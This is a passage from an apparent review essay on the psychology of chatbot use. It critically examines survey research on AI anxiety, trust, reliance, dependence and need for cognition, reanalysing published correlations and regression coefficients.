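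In the survey by De Winter and colleagues, people with more concerns about ChatGPT used it less often, which fits this prediction. In *Predictors of High School Students’ Intentions and Behaviors*, AI anxiety did not predict whether students intended to use AI learning tools (β = 0.056), but more anxious students asked AI for help less (β = −0.112), used its output less (β = −0.247) and evaluated its answers less (β = −0.131). They may have evaluated answers less simply because they had fewer to evaluate, but the result is still a reason not to assume that anxious users are careful.

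The opposite prediction is that fear drives people towards chatbots, and the student survey that Dolan describes supports it. The best predictor of dependence was "competitive conformity", the tendency to do what classmates do to avoid a disadvantage. It was a stronger predictor than the belief that AI saves time, which was stronger than the belief that AI improves the work. PsyPost's *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* covers a related survey of 557 American adults, which included items on exhaustion from keeping up with AI and anxiety at seeing others use it.

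Fear could also lead to dependence without rivalry. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* draws on research into safety-seeking behaviour, the things anxious people do to feel secure for the moment. A student who is unsure of an essay can end the uncertainty by letting AI write it. The relief makes the same choice more likely next time, and the student gets no evidence that they could have written the essay themselves.

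Anxiety about AI could reduce use in some people and increase it in others. A clerk who dreads an AI training course may avoid the technology, while an illustrator who fears being replaced by it may use it every day. Kim, Lee and Lim surveyed only people who already used AI, which excluded anyone whose anxiety had kept them from using it at all, so their survey probably underestimates avoidance.

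### Frenkenberg and Hochman's survey

Frenkenberg and Hochman (2025) tested these ideas most directly in *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It*. In October 2024 they surveyed 242 adults aged 18 to 73, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most lived in English-speaking countries. Respondents who were unfamiliar with AI tools went straight to the end of the questionnaire, so this survey also provides little evidence about complete avoidance.

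The respondents completed the Wang and Wang scale, a dependence scale and a questionnaire on motives for using AI. The motives included finding AI useful, enjoying it and feeling able to learn it. The main correlations were:

| Measures | r |
|---|---|
| AI anxiety and dependence | −0.02 |
| Use and dependence | 0.27 |
| Motives and dependence | 0.55 |
| AI anxiety and motives | −0.40 |
| Use and motives | 0.27 |

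Frenkenberg and Hochman expected anxious people to be more dependent, but found a correlation of −0.02. With 242 respondents, this is compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.11, so the survey rules out anything more than a weak positive link in similar people. The LLM-D12 survey also found no link. The strong correlation between motives and dependence agrees with the studies of performance expectancy described earlier.

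A correlation near zero can hide two tendencies that cancel out. In this survey anxious people had weaker motives for using AI, and people with weaker motives were less dependent, so anxiety should have gone with lower dependence. It did not, which suggests that something pushed the other way. The formula used earlier for two predictors gives the association between anxiety and dependence among people with equal motives:

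β for AI anxiety = (−0.02 − 0.55 × (−0.40)) / (1 − 0.40²) = 0.24

Frenkenberg and Hochman do not report this figure, which follows from their rounded correlations. It suggests that, of two people who find AI equally useful and enjoyable, the one who worries more about it tends to be somewhat more dependent on it. Both predictions would then be partly right, because anxiety would weaken the wish to use AI but add to dependence among those who want to use it. However, if anxiety and dependence both influence motives, comparing only people with equal motives can create a link between anxiety and dependence that does not otherwise exist.

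Frenkenberg and Hochman also propose that AI anxiety has two dimensions: "anticipatory anxiety", the fear of disruption that AI may bring, and "annihilation anxiety", the fear for human identity and autonomy. Their scales for these dimensions correlated with the Wang and Wang scale at 0.45 and 0.51. But the sample items for the two scales do not mention AI. One is about feeling panicky as an anxiety-provoking event approaches, and another is about worrying that one will lose one's sense of self. The results therefore show that people who are anxious in general tend to be more anxious about AI, but not that AI anxiety has these two dimensions.

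### The claim that moderate users are least anxious

Frenkenberg and Hochman's most striking claim is that AI anxiety follows a U shape, falling as people get used to AI and rising again when they use it a great deal. They tested it by predicting anxiety from use and from the square of use:

anxiety = a + b₁ × use + b₂ × use²

The paper reports a coefficient of −0.69 for use (b₁, standard error 0.29, p = 0.047) and 0.94 for use squared (b₂, standard error 0.04, p = 0.007). Because b₂ is positive, the curve bends upwards. Use and its square together explained 8.6% of the variance in anxiety.

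The figures for b₂ are inconsistent. The coefficient is 23.5 times its standard error (0.94 / 0.04), which would give a p-value of almost zero, whereas a p-value of 0.007 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7. The coefficient also cannot be in raw scale points, because going from 4 to 5 on the use scale would then raise anxiety by 0.94 × (25 − 16) − 0.69, or 7.8 points, on a scale that spans only six.

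The likeliest explanation is that the paper prints standardised coefficients beside standard errors in raw points. Two standardised coefficients imply a particular share of explained variance, which depends on the correlation r between the two predictors:

R² = β₁² + β₂² + 2 × β₁ × β₂ × r

Use and its square rise almost in step, so the correlation between them, r, is close to 1. An r of 0.98 gives an R² of 0.088, close to the reported 0.086. A similar check supports the paper's other curved result, for annihilation anxiety. If its coefficients are treated as standardised, they imply a simple correlation between use and annihilation anxiety of about −0.05, and the paper reports −0.06.

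If this reading is right, heavier users were somewhat more anxious, although the abstract reports no link between frequent use and anxiety. The curve is lowest at a use score of about 3.2, while respondents averaged 4.42 with a standard deviation of 0.93. Perhaps one person in ten scored below 3.2, so the falling side of the U is based on about two dozen people. Most of the sample is on the rising side, and the coefficients imply an overall correlation of about 0.23 between use and AI anxiety.

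Even with flawless figures, a significant squared term would not prove a U shape, because it shows only that the line bends. Suppose that average anxiety at five levels of use is 4.5, 3.9, 3.6, 3.5 and 3.5 (invented numbers). Anxiety falls and then levels off, and it never rises. The best-fitting curve of this type is nonetheless

anxiety = 5.22 − 0.84 × use + 0.10 × use²

which turns upwards at a use level of 4.2. The upturn comes from the formula, since a curve with a squared term has to turn somewhere.

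To show a U shape, researchers would need to find that anxiety falls reliably with use up to a turning point and rises reliably after it. The two-lines test checks this by fitting a separate straight line to each side and requiring both slopes to be significant and opposite in sign. The turning point should also lie well inside the range of the data, with plenty of people on either side, which here would mean recruiting many more light users. To test whether more use eventually makes people anxious, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, because heavy users may have been more anxious from the start.

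The results for annihilation anxiety add to the doubt because they followed the opposite pattern, an upside-down U in which moderate users were the most anxious, even though the two anxieties correlated at 0.51. Frenkenberg and Hochman looked for this curve only after finding no straight-line relationship, and it explained just 2.6% of the variance (p = 0.050). They offer a separate explanation for each curve, but chance could account for at least one of them.

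### Studies that link AI anxiety to dependence

Frenkenberg and Hochman found no link, but Morales-García, Sairitupa-Sanchez and colleagues (2025) found a strong one in *Influence of Self-Efficacy in the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Anxiety*, a survey of 528 university students in Peru. Anxiety about AI correlated with dependence on AI at 0.71. Confidence in using AI (AI self-efficacy) correlated with dependence at 0.61 and with anxiety at 0.43. Their regression gives β = 1.131 for anxiety and 0.610 for self-efficacy, but these coefficients are probably unstandardised. With these two predictors alone, the published correlations imply standardised values of about 0.55 and 0.37, which are still large.

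Much of the link may come from the dependence scale, which overlaps with AI anxiety. The overlap is clearest in two items from *Development and validation of a scale for dependence on artificial intelligence* (Morales-García, Sairitupa-Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a concern about "being left behind in my tasks or projects" without AI and the statement "I fear that AI might replace my current skills or abilities". In that study's sample, the item about replacement had the highest average of the five (2.80 out of 5) and the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale (0.54, against 0.73 to 0.80 for the others). It evidently measures something a little different from needing AI.

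Dagnino and colleagues object in particular to the overlap in the 2025 study. The problem looks serious because the scale correlated more strongly with AI anxiety in Peru (0.71) than with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in Tiring and İslamoğlu's Turkish study (0.517).

Overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Dagnino and colleagues list Frenkenberg and Hochman among the users of the same dependence scale, but Frenkenberg and Hochman found a correlation of −0.02. They may have used a different version of the scale, because they quote an item about relying heavily on AI for tasks that is not among the original five. Their version was also less internally consistent (alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.87). The samples differed too, and young students face examinations and an uncertain job market, whereas the Prolific respondents were 34 on average.

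The positive correlation between confidence and anxiety in Peru is also odd, because confident students are usually less anxious. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* surveyed 400 Chinese undergraduates and found a correlation of −0.48 between the same two characteristics. Perhaps students in Peru who used AI more had both more skill and more to worry about. Alternatively, some of the Peruvian students may have tended to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise all three correlations.

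The Chinese survey is the better evidence for a link between anxiety and dependence. It used the full Wang and Wang scale and a different, 22-item dependence scale. Anxiety correlated with dependence at 0.53, and still predicted it when the researchers held AI self-efficacy constant (β = 0.38). They conclude that anxiety increases dependence partly by lowering students' confidence in using AI. Anxiety seemed to go with a sharper drop in confidence among students who knew more about AI, although the researchers had expected knowledge to protect them.

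The dependence and anxiety measures still overlap. A student who has noticed a growing need for AI may well agree that AI "may make us dependent", which counts towards the anxiety score. The dependence scores are also hard to interpret. More than half the students used AI no more than twice a week, yet the average dependence score was 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5, and frequency of use did not predict dependence. Agreement with the dependence items may partly reflect general unease about AI, in which case it would correlate with AI anxiety regardless of how much a student used AI.

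### Worry about jobs and worry about learning

Frenkenberg and Hochman's study and the Chinese survey both used the total anxiety score. If worry about learning keeps people away from AI and worry about jobs leads them to use it, the total score's correlation with dependence could be positive, negative or near zero, depending on which worry is more common in the sample. It could be negative among clerks worried mainly about learning, for example, and positive among illustrators worried mainly about their jobs. Analysing the parts of the Wang and Wang scale separately would be a simple way to check.

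Workplace research has begun to distinguish between different worries about AI. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), employees who expected or saw changes in their work used AI more often and for longer. Those who felt a threat to their status or position tended to use it less deeply, although this result was not consistently significant. The prospect of change may lead people to practise using AI, while a threat to their standing may make them hold back. But the data are self-reported and show only associations, so heavy AI use may also lead people to notice changes in their work.

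Uğur and Dursun measured worry about jobs separately from openness to learning about AI in a survey of 1,151 adults in Türkiye between July and October 2024. People who used AI were more anxious about it than people who did not, and scored higher on technoparanoia (worry about surveillance and control) and sociotechnical blindness. These differences were small, between 0.17 and 0.29 standard deviations, and Uğur and Dursun do not report a similar difference for worry about jobs. People who were keen to learn about AI and confident with technology were less anxious in general. However, being open to learning about AI is not the same as having no anxiety about learning it, and comparing users with non-users does not show whether heavy users differ from occasional ones.

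Using AI may give people reasons to worry about their jobs. The polling company Gallup warns that daily use can create a fear of displacement, particularly among workers whose employers do not explain what AI means for their role. Gallup also compared the same workers over time and found that when their fear of AI rose, their engagement with the job tended to fall and their intention to leave tended to rise. An illustrator who sees a chatbot's pictures improve every month has better grounds for anxiety than someone who has never tried one, so heavy users' anxiety may partly reflect what they have learned about the tools.

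## Trust in language models and reliance on them

People can be anxious about AI and still trust it. An illustrator, for example, may fear losing her job to a chatbot because she thinks its pictures are good. Trust seems more likely than anxiety to explain why people rely on chatbots, since they presumably give a chatbot work they expect it to do well. But researchers use "trust" to mean a belief, a willingness, a personality trait and sometimes an action, and a person can have one of these without the others.

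### Trust, perceived trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system for something that matters, even though it might fail. It does not imply dependence, which is difficulty doing without the system. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions involve risk, so using a chatbot when nothing is at stake does not require trust.

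Perceived trustworthiness is a belief about a system, and it does not determine whether a person will take the risk of relying on it. An accountant may believe that a chatbot gets tax rules right 19 times out of 20 but refuse to file a client's return based on its answer, because she would be liable for any error. Her trainee may hold the same belief and file the return. A system's actual trustworthiness can differ from both how trustworthy people believe it is and how willing they are to rely on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* that a technically sound system does not automatically win its users' trust.

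Some people also tend to trust machines in general. In the survey by de Winter and colleagues, ChatGPT use was much more closely linked to a good opinion of ChatGPT than to this tendency. Wu, Liew and Dorahy (2025), in *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling*, call their measure "dispositional trust", but the example they give is "I think that CAI [conversational AI] is competent and effective in providing mental support". This statement is about one kind of system, so it measures perceived trustworthiness.

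Reliance on a chatbot is a behavior, so an observer could measure it, for example by counting how many of the chatbot's answers an accountant accepts. Only she can report how much she trusts it. She may rely on it without trusting it if her firm requires her to use it, or trust it but still do the work herself if she enjoys doing so.

Questionnaires often combine beliefs about chatbots with willingness to depend on them. Qiu and colleagues used the Human-Computer Trust Scale, whose 12 items cover risk, benevolence, competence and reciprocity. One item, that chatbots perform their role very well, expresses a belief, while another, that the respondent could depend on the chatbot completely, is closer to willingness. The total score does not show whether a respondent has the belief or the willingness.

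### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Overtrust is more trust than the system deserves, and undertrust is less.

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and that a user accepts 95 of the answers. There are 20 wrong answers and the user rejects only five answers, so at least 15 wrong answers get through. The actual number depends on which five the user rejects:

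| Answers the user rejects | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong ones | 15 | 0 |
| Five at random (on average) | 19 | 4 |
| Five right ones | 20 | 5 |

The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is at least the acceptance rate minus the accuracy, here 95% − 80% = 15%. Lowering the acceptance rate to match the accuracy is not enough, because a user who accepts 80 of 100 answers at random will, on average, accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones. The user also has to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is difficult when a chatbot writes both equally fluently.

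Whether accepting so many wrong answers is overreliance depends on how serious the mistakes are. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, checking an answer takes three minutes and always reveals a mistake, and each unnoticed mistake wastes ten minutes. Checking every answer takes 300 minutes, while accepting them all wastes only 200, so it is sensible not to check. If each unnoticed mistake wastes an hour, accepting every answer wastes 1,200 minutes and is reckless.

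Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, quote a narrower definition of overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations. This would include accepting any of the 15 wrong answers, whatever the consequences, but would exclude a student handing in a correct but mediocre essay to avoid practising.

Surveys usually cannot show whether people trust chatbots too much or too little, because a score on a trust scale, such as 36 out of 60, does not correspond to a particular level of model accuracy. None of the surveys described below recorded how accurate the chatbots' answers were, so they can show only who trusts chatbots more than others do.

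### What goes with trust

The broadest evidence comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*. They combined 65 papers on AI assistants, with 44,803 participants in all. Trust correlated with the intention to use an assistant at 0.409, so the two share about 17% of their variance. Most of the associations were stronger in Eastern samples, such as those from China, Japan and India, than in Western ones:

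| Association | All studies | Eastern samples | Western samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and trust | 0.421 | 0.694 | 0.233 |
| Performance and trust | 0.430 | 0.485 | 0.227 |
| Social presence and trust | 0.440 | 0.453 | 0.167 |
| Human-likeness and trust | 0.281 | 0.346 | 0.177 |
| Trust and intention to use | 0.409 | 0.557 | 0.328 |

Social presence is the feeling of being in someone's company. People also trusted an assistant more when others around them favoured it (0.445) and when it was easy to use (0.315), and less when they thought it risky (−0.344). These three associations did not differ significantly between the regions. Trust was more closely tied to intention to use for practical assistants, such as those in healthcare and finance (0.486), than for those in retail and the home (0.285), perhaps because mistakes by practical assistants can have more serious consequences.

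For every association averaged, more than 60% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The papers date from 2015 to 2024, so many probably concern voice assistants and customer-service bots rather than language models.

The method may also have distorted some figures. Where a paper gave no correlation, the researchers estimated one from β as 0.98 × β + 0.05. This estimate can be far off when the predictors are correlated. For performance expectancy in the Peruvian survey by Marquez Yauri and colleagues, the formula would give 0.74 instead of the 0.32 calculated earlier.

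In individual surveys, people who trust AI more also tend to have stronger intentions to use it. In *Preservice mathematics teachers' AI adoption intentions*, a survey of 130 trainee teachers in South Africa, trust predicted intention (β = 0.38) more strongly than usefulness did (β = 0.26). Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between trust and intention among 239 American adults who had never used AI for counselling. Just after reading the same article about AI counselling, respondents rated how competent it was at mental support and how likely they were to try it if they needed such support. These questions are so similar that a high correlation was almost inevitable, and the survey cannot show whether anyone went on to use AI counselling.

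### Trust among users of emotional support

In November 2025, Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and five countries of continental Europe about their use of chatbots rather than their intention to use them. Of the respondents, 1,343 had used a chatbot for emotional support, and the share ranged from 20% in France to 59% in the United Kingdom. The researchers analysed only these 1,343 users.

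Users trusted a chatbot more if they thought it protected their privacy (β = 0.486), adapted to them personally (β = 0.261) and seemed human (β = 0.153). They trusted it less if they thought it biased (β = −0.111). Those who trusted it more reported using it more often (β = 0.348), but the benefits they saw in it, such as constant availability, predicted use more strongly (β = 0.476).

The researchers also conclude that older, less educated and poorer users "bypass" trust and use chatbots for practical reasons. The link between trust and use was not significant among people aged 45 and over or among those without a college degree. They treat a similar result for people of low social status as tentative. The unstandardized coefficient for trust was 0.077 among people without a degree and 0.556 among those with an undergraduate degree.

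This conclusion may largely reflect the overlap between trust and perceived benefits, which correlated at about 0.80. When two predictors are that similar, a regression has difficulty separating their effects. Among people without a degree, the coefficient for trust was lower than in the whole sample, while the coefficient for benefits was higher (1.219 compared with 0.766). These users may well trust chatbots as much as anyone else. The simple correlation between trust and use in each group would help to settle this.

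Wang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 159 people about using chatbots for social anxiety and interviewed 17. People with severe symptoms were more willing to use a chatbot and valued its apparent empathy and lack of judgement, whereas those with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy. Trust based on apparent empathy and lack of judgement could persist despite many factual mistakes.

### Trust among pupils in Shanghai

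Qiu and colleagues surveyed 152 pupils, aged about 16 on average, at three schools in Shanghai. They expected trust in chatbots to be higher among pupils with more AI literacy (knowledge of AI and skill in using it), a settled sense of identity, more psychological resilience and less social anxiety. Only resilience correlated significantly with trust (r = 0.183), accounting for about 3% of the variance. With four correlations tested, one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

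The difference between boys and girls was much larger, at about 0.64 standard deviations. Boys averaged 39.11 on the 12-item trust scale and girls averaged 34.52. The researchers had not predicted this difference and do not explain it.

The researchers also interviewed 15 of the pupils, all experienced users, and concluded that the traits hardly mattered because trust was uniformly high. One pupil said that if they had chosen B on a question they were unsure of and the chatbot answered D, they would "definitely believe it". But the average trust score in the survey was only 36.2 on a scale from 12 to 60, almost exactly the midpoint. Perhaps the pupils trusted chatbots with homework, the main topic of the interviews, but not with the broader matters the scale covers.

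The interviews show more about how pupils respond to mistakes. Fourteen of the 15 pupils had received poor answers, including invented references for an essay, but few had stopped using chatbots. Many blamed the way they had asked the question and tried again with different wording. One would open a new chat after repeated errors. At most, they asked fewer questions of the kind that had gone wrong. This behaviour could be well calibrated if the chatbots were reliable on other subjects. It could also be overtrust, since a pupil who blames each wrong answer on the wording of the question will never conclude that the chatbot is unreliable. The interviews included few people who might have given up on chatbots.

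### From trust to reliance

Intending to use a chatbot, or even using it often, is different from acting on what it produces. *Latent Profile Analysis of AI Literacy and Trust in Mathematics Teachers*, a 2024 survey of 489 teachers in China, comes closer to measuring reliance. It uses the term "AI dependency" but defines it as how far teachers rely on AI for teaching and administrative work. Three of the 37 studies reviewed by Dagnino and colleagues also blurred the terms, using "dependence" and "reliance" as synonyms and defining neither.

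The researchers sorted the teachers into five groups by AI literacy and trust, from "Basic AI Engagement" to "AI Expertise and Confidence". Groups with more literacy and trust relied more on AI and scored lower on self-confidence, problem-solving, critical thinking, creative thinking and collaboration.

Teachers with higher AI literacy relied on AI more, even though knowledge of AI should help people notice its mistakes. A teacher who knows how to get a good lesson plan from a chatbot has more reason to ask for one. The grouping makes it hard to separate literacy from trust, because only one group, "Developing AI Literacy, Skeptical of AI", has a name that suggests the two diverged. The study is cross-sectional, so the lower skills are differences between teachers, not observed declines. Teachers who doubted their own problem-solving may have turned to AI for that reason.

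Lee and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, studied how and how much people rely on AI. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for office and other knowledge work, and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each task, the workers said whether they had thought critically, for example by checking the tone of an email or testing a piece of code. They also rated whether AI had made six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, easier or harder.

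Workers with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) adds that workers with more confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output also reported more of it, and that general trust in generative AI did not significantly predict critical thinking.

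The contrast between general trust and confidence about a particular task suggests that how carefully people check a chatbot's work depends on the task. A programmer may accept a chatbot's regular expressions without checking them but test every line of its security code. A questionnaire about trust in AI as a whole would give this programmer a single score covering both.

Less critical thinking is not necessarily a fault, however. Workers tended to rely on AI without much scrutiny in routine and low-stakes tasks, where that may be sensible, as the example with checking times showed. The regression controlled for task type, but broad categories can't capture how serious each mistake would be. The workers also rated their own thinking, and those who trust an answer may forget that they briefly considered it. Lee and colleagues note that a person who uses an answer unedited may have thought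 hard before deciding not to change it.

Overreliance is therefore only one possible explanation of the survey's results. To show overreliance, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and whether confident workers accepted more of them.

### Doubt and dependence

Even if trust leads people to rely on chatbots, doubt may not protect them from dependence. A student might know that a chatbot invents references and still be unable to start an essay without it. Dependence concerns how people feel without the chatbot, so they can be dependent on it without believing its answers.

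Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, studied this directly. A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or unsupported. In October 2025 the researchers showed 546 people in China a picture of a conversation with a chatbot about the approval of a quantum-encryption standard, a subject on which few people could judge the answer for themselves. Half the participants read that experts had verified the answer, and half that it contained fabricated information. The answer was the same for everyone. The participants then completed questionnaires with scores from 1 to 7:

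| Average score | "Accurate" label | "Fabricated" label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in generative AI | 5.50 | 4.43 |
| Doubt about relying on it | 2.92 | 5.14 |
| Sense that its errors are manageable | 4.67 | 3.71 |
| Frustration | 2.51 | 4.25 |
| Dependence | 3.25 | 2.94 |

The "fabricated" label lowered trust by 1.2 standard deviations and raised doubt by almost 2.5. The paper calls this doubt "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. Dependence was only 0.38 standard deviations lower among people who saw that label. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one in ten of them scored above the midpoint for dependence, compared with about one in five of the others. Most people who saw that label had doubts, so at least some doubters were probably dependent.

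The four dependence items cover using AI to escape personal problems, failing to cut down, feeling uncomfortable without access, and harm to work or study. Looking at a picture for a minute cannot change whether AI has already harmed someone's studies. The small difference in dependence may have arisen because people who had just read that a chatbot makes things up were less inclined to describe themselves as needing it. If so, dependence scores partly reflect a person's current opinion of AI, which may also explain some of the correlation between trust and dependence in surveys.

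The two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers did not measure dependence beforehand, and students made up 78% of the group with the "accurate" label but 63% of the other. Such a gap would rarely arise by chance if each person were equally likely to join either group. Adjusting for occupation and education hardly changed the results, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

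Across all participants, trust correlated with dependence at 0.649, far higher than the 0.343 that Liu, Zhuang and Wang found among students in writing courses. The label does not explain the correlation, because the published averages and standard deviations imply almost the same correlation within the groups. People who doubted more tended to be less dependent, with a correlation of −0.327.

This association changed direction when the researchers held the label, trust, frustration and the sense of manageable errors constant. Each additional point of doubt then went with 0.196 more points of dependence. A simpler calculation with only trust and doubt shows how this can happen. The paper's figures imply that the two correlate at about −0.71, so

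β for doubt = (−0.327 − 0.649 × (−0.71)) / (1 − 0.71²) = 0.27

Doubters usually trust AI less, and people who trust it less tend to depend on it less. Among people with equal trust, however, those with more doubt are slightly more dependent.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who need a tool but doubt it remain in conflict because they cannot easily give it up. The wording of the questions suggests a more mundane explanation. One of the doubt items is "I wondered if I really needed to rely on this model's response". Someone who already suspects that they use AI too much is likely to agree with this and also to report failed attempts to cut down.

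The adjusted result is also fragile. The four reactions correlated with one another at between 0.59 and 0.75 in absolute value, which makes their effects hard to separate. The four doubt items had an alpha of 0.994, which requires an average correlation of about 0.98, so either the items are near-duplicates or many people gave the same answer to all four. The unadjusted negative correlation is therefore the safer finding. More doubt goes with somewhat less dependence, but people with doubts can still be dependent.

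People who rated their AI skills higher were more dependent (r = 0.307), similar to the result for the mathematics teachers. But people can misjudge their own skill. Although most of the pupils Qiu and colleagues interviewed thought they understood AI well, they could say little about how it works beyond that it chats and answers questions.

### Does trust lead to dependence?

Trust could lead to dependence through reliance. The argument has three premises:

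1. People who trust a chatbot more rely on it more.
2. People who rely on it more lose some of the skill or confidence they need to work without it.
3. People who have lost that skill or confidence find it distressing or difficult to do without the chatbot.

Surveys of trust, intention and use support the link between trust and reliance, as does the greater reliance among mathematics teachers with more literacy and trust. Trust could increase reliance without being necessary for it, since people also rely on systems they do not trust when an employer requires it, a deadline is close or the alternative is expensive. Someone who cannot afford a therapist may confide in a chatbot despite serious misgivings. The main weakness of the evidence is that most of it consists of people's own reports of what they have done or intend to do.

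Reliance on AI plausibly erodes skill because people get less practice. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which a machine that takes over routine work leaves its operators unprepared for the exceptions it cannot handle. Dagnino and colleagues describe an experiment that also fits, in which students did worse once they lost AI assistance. However, people with less confidence may rely on AI more to begin with, which would produce the same differences between the teachers. Reliance can also give people another kind of practice. The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey spent less effort on producing material and more on checking and combining it. Similarly, a programmer who reviews a chatbot's code all day may become a better reviewer.

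The step from lost skill to dependence is the most doubtful. Many people can no longer do long division but are not uneasy about it, because they always have a calculator. Losing a skill causes distress only if a person expects to need it. People can also be dependent without having lost a skill. A hesitant user may be able to choose lunch but still feel unable to do so without asking a chatbot.

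Liu and colleagues propose a more direct route from trust to dependence that does not involve skill. They suggest that people who trust a chatbot find it reassuring, so other sources of help seem less necessary, and that those who use it to cope with problems come to feel that they need it. This fits their dependence items, which are about escape and control rather than ability. But if trust sustains the need, a sharp loss of trust should reduce it. In their experiment, a fall of 1.2 standard deviations in trust came with a much smaller difference in dependence, though habits may take longer than a few minutes to weaken.

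Dependence may also lead people to trust chatbots. Someone who cannot work without a chatbot has a motive to believe it is reliable, because otherwise they would have to admit that they need something they should not trust. They may dismiss a wrong answer as an exception, or blame their own question, as many of the pupils in Shanghai did. A survey would find the same correlation if trust led to dependence instead. Experiments that change people's trust and measure their dependence weeks later could help distinguish the two explanations.

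## Need for cognition and chatbot use

Acceptance, AI anxiety and perceived trustworthiness are attitudes to AI, whereas need for cognition is a more general trait. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty described it in 1982. People high in need for cognition enjoy effortful thinking for its own sake and, despite the word "need", do not necessarily feel that they lack anything. People low in it prefer to think no harder than they have to. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note in *To Trust or to Think* that people with a high need for cognition look for more information and think about it more deeply. Those with a low need for cognition rely more on surface cues, such as whether a celebrity is the source.

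### What the scale measures

In 1984 Cacioppo, Petty and Kao published an 18-item need for cognition scale that researchers still use. A typical item is "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Other items describe a preference for tasks that need little thought. Researchers usually reverse the scores on these so that agreeing with everything does not produce a high total. Coelho and colleagues later produced a six-item version.

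The six-item version of the scale is about as reliable as the 18-item one. *From cognitive need to problematic use* (Kong, Dong et al., 2026) reports an alpha of 0.91 for the 18 items among Chinese students, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe et al., 2026) reports 0.90 for the six items among British adults. By the formula for alpha given earlier, the average correlation between items was about 0.36 in the long version and 0.60 in the short one. The six items are therefore more similar to one another and probably cover a narrower range of thinking, although the difference could also come from the samples.

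Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, is distinct from intelligence. A mediocre chess player may spend every evening on chess problems. Researchers also measure the two differently. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), 471 adults completed the 18-item need for cognition scale, which has no right or wrong answers, and a reasoning test in which each question has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

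Critical thinking is also an ability, which *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, defines as analysing, evaluating and questioning information and solving problems creatively. A lawyer may be excellent at finding flaws in a contract but glad to let a chatbot do it. AI literacy is narrower, since it concerns only AI. In Kong and colleagues' survey, its correlation with need for cognition was only 0.20, so the two shared 4% of their variance.

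People who like to think also tend to be good at it. In Maier and colleagues' study, people with a higher need for cognition did better on a fractions test they took without help. If researchers don't measure skill, a link they find between need for cognition and chatbot use may therefore partly reflect a link between skill and chatbot use.

### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that people who dislike mental effort will come to depend on chatbots. A chatbot can write an essay or solve an equation within seconds, which appeals more to people who find the work unpleasant. Relief at avoiding the work could then reinforce the habit, as it may in anxious students.

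The opposite prediction is that people who enjoy thinking will use chatbots more because they have more uses for them, such as comparing explanations, asking follow-up questions and testing their own views against objections.

The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of use. For example, one history student might paste in an essay question and submit the answer, while another argues with the chatbot about the causes of the First World War. The second student spends far more time with it but does more of the thinking. Need for cognition could therefore correlate with both more hours of use and less dependence. The second student could still become dependent, though, by coming to find history dull without the chatbot to argue with.

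### The survey by Kong and colleagues

Kong and colleagues tested the first prediction with students at one large Chinese university. At the start of a semester, 580 students completed the need for cognition scale and five items on pleasant feelings about using generative AI, such as relief and satisfaction after solving a difficult assignment with it. Four weeks later, they answered questions about academic stress, AI literacy, problematic use and using AI to avoid effort. The researchers had usable answers from both surveys for 452 students. These students were 21 years old on average, and all used generative AI for their studies at least once a week. The problematic use scale has seven items adapted from a questionnaire on internet use, for example "I find it difficult to stop using Generative AI".

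Students with a higher need for cognition reported less problematic use (r = −0.28), and the two measures shared about 8% of their variance. The average need for cognition was 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a student one standard deviation below it would still score 3.37, above the midpoint. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who really dislike thinking.

The researchers propose that need for cognition and problematic use are linked by a chain with three steps:

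1. Students with a lower need for cognition have more pleasant feelings when AI solves a problem for them (β = −0.41 between need for cognition and pleasant feelings).
2. Students with more pleasant feelings are more inclined to use AI to avoid effort (β = 0.45).
3. Students who are more inclined to avoid effort report more problematic use (β = 0.30).

The size of the chain is the product of the three coefficients:

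−0.41 × 0.45 × 0.30 = −0.055

A student whose need for cognition is one standard deviation lower than another's would be 0.055 standard deviations higher on problematic use because of the chain, or about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. The total association is about five times as large, at 0.28 standard deviations or 0.24 points.

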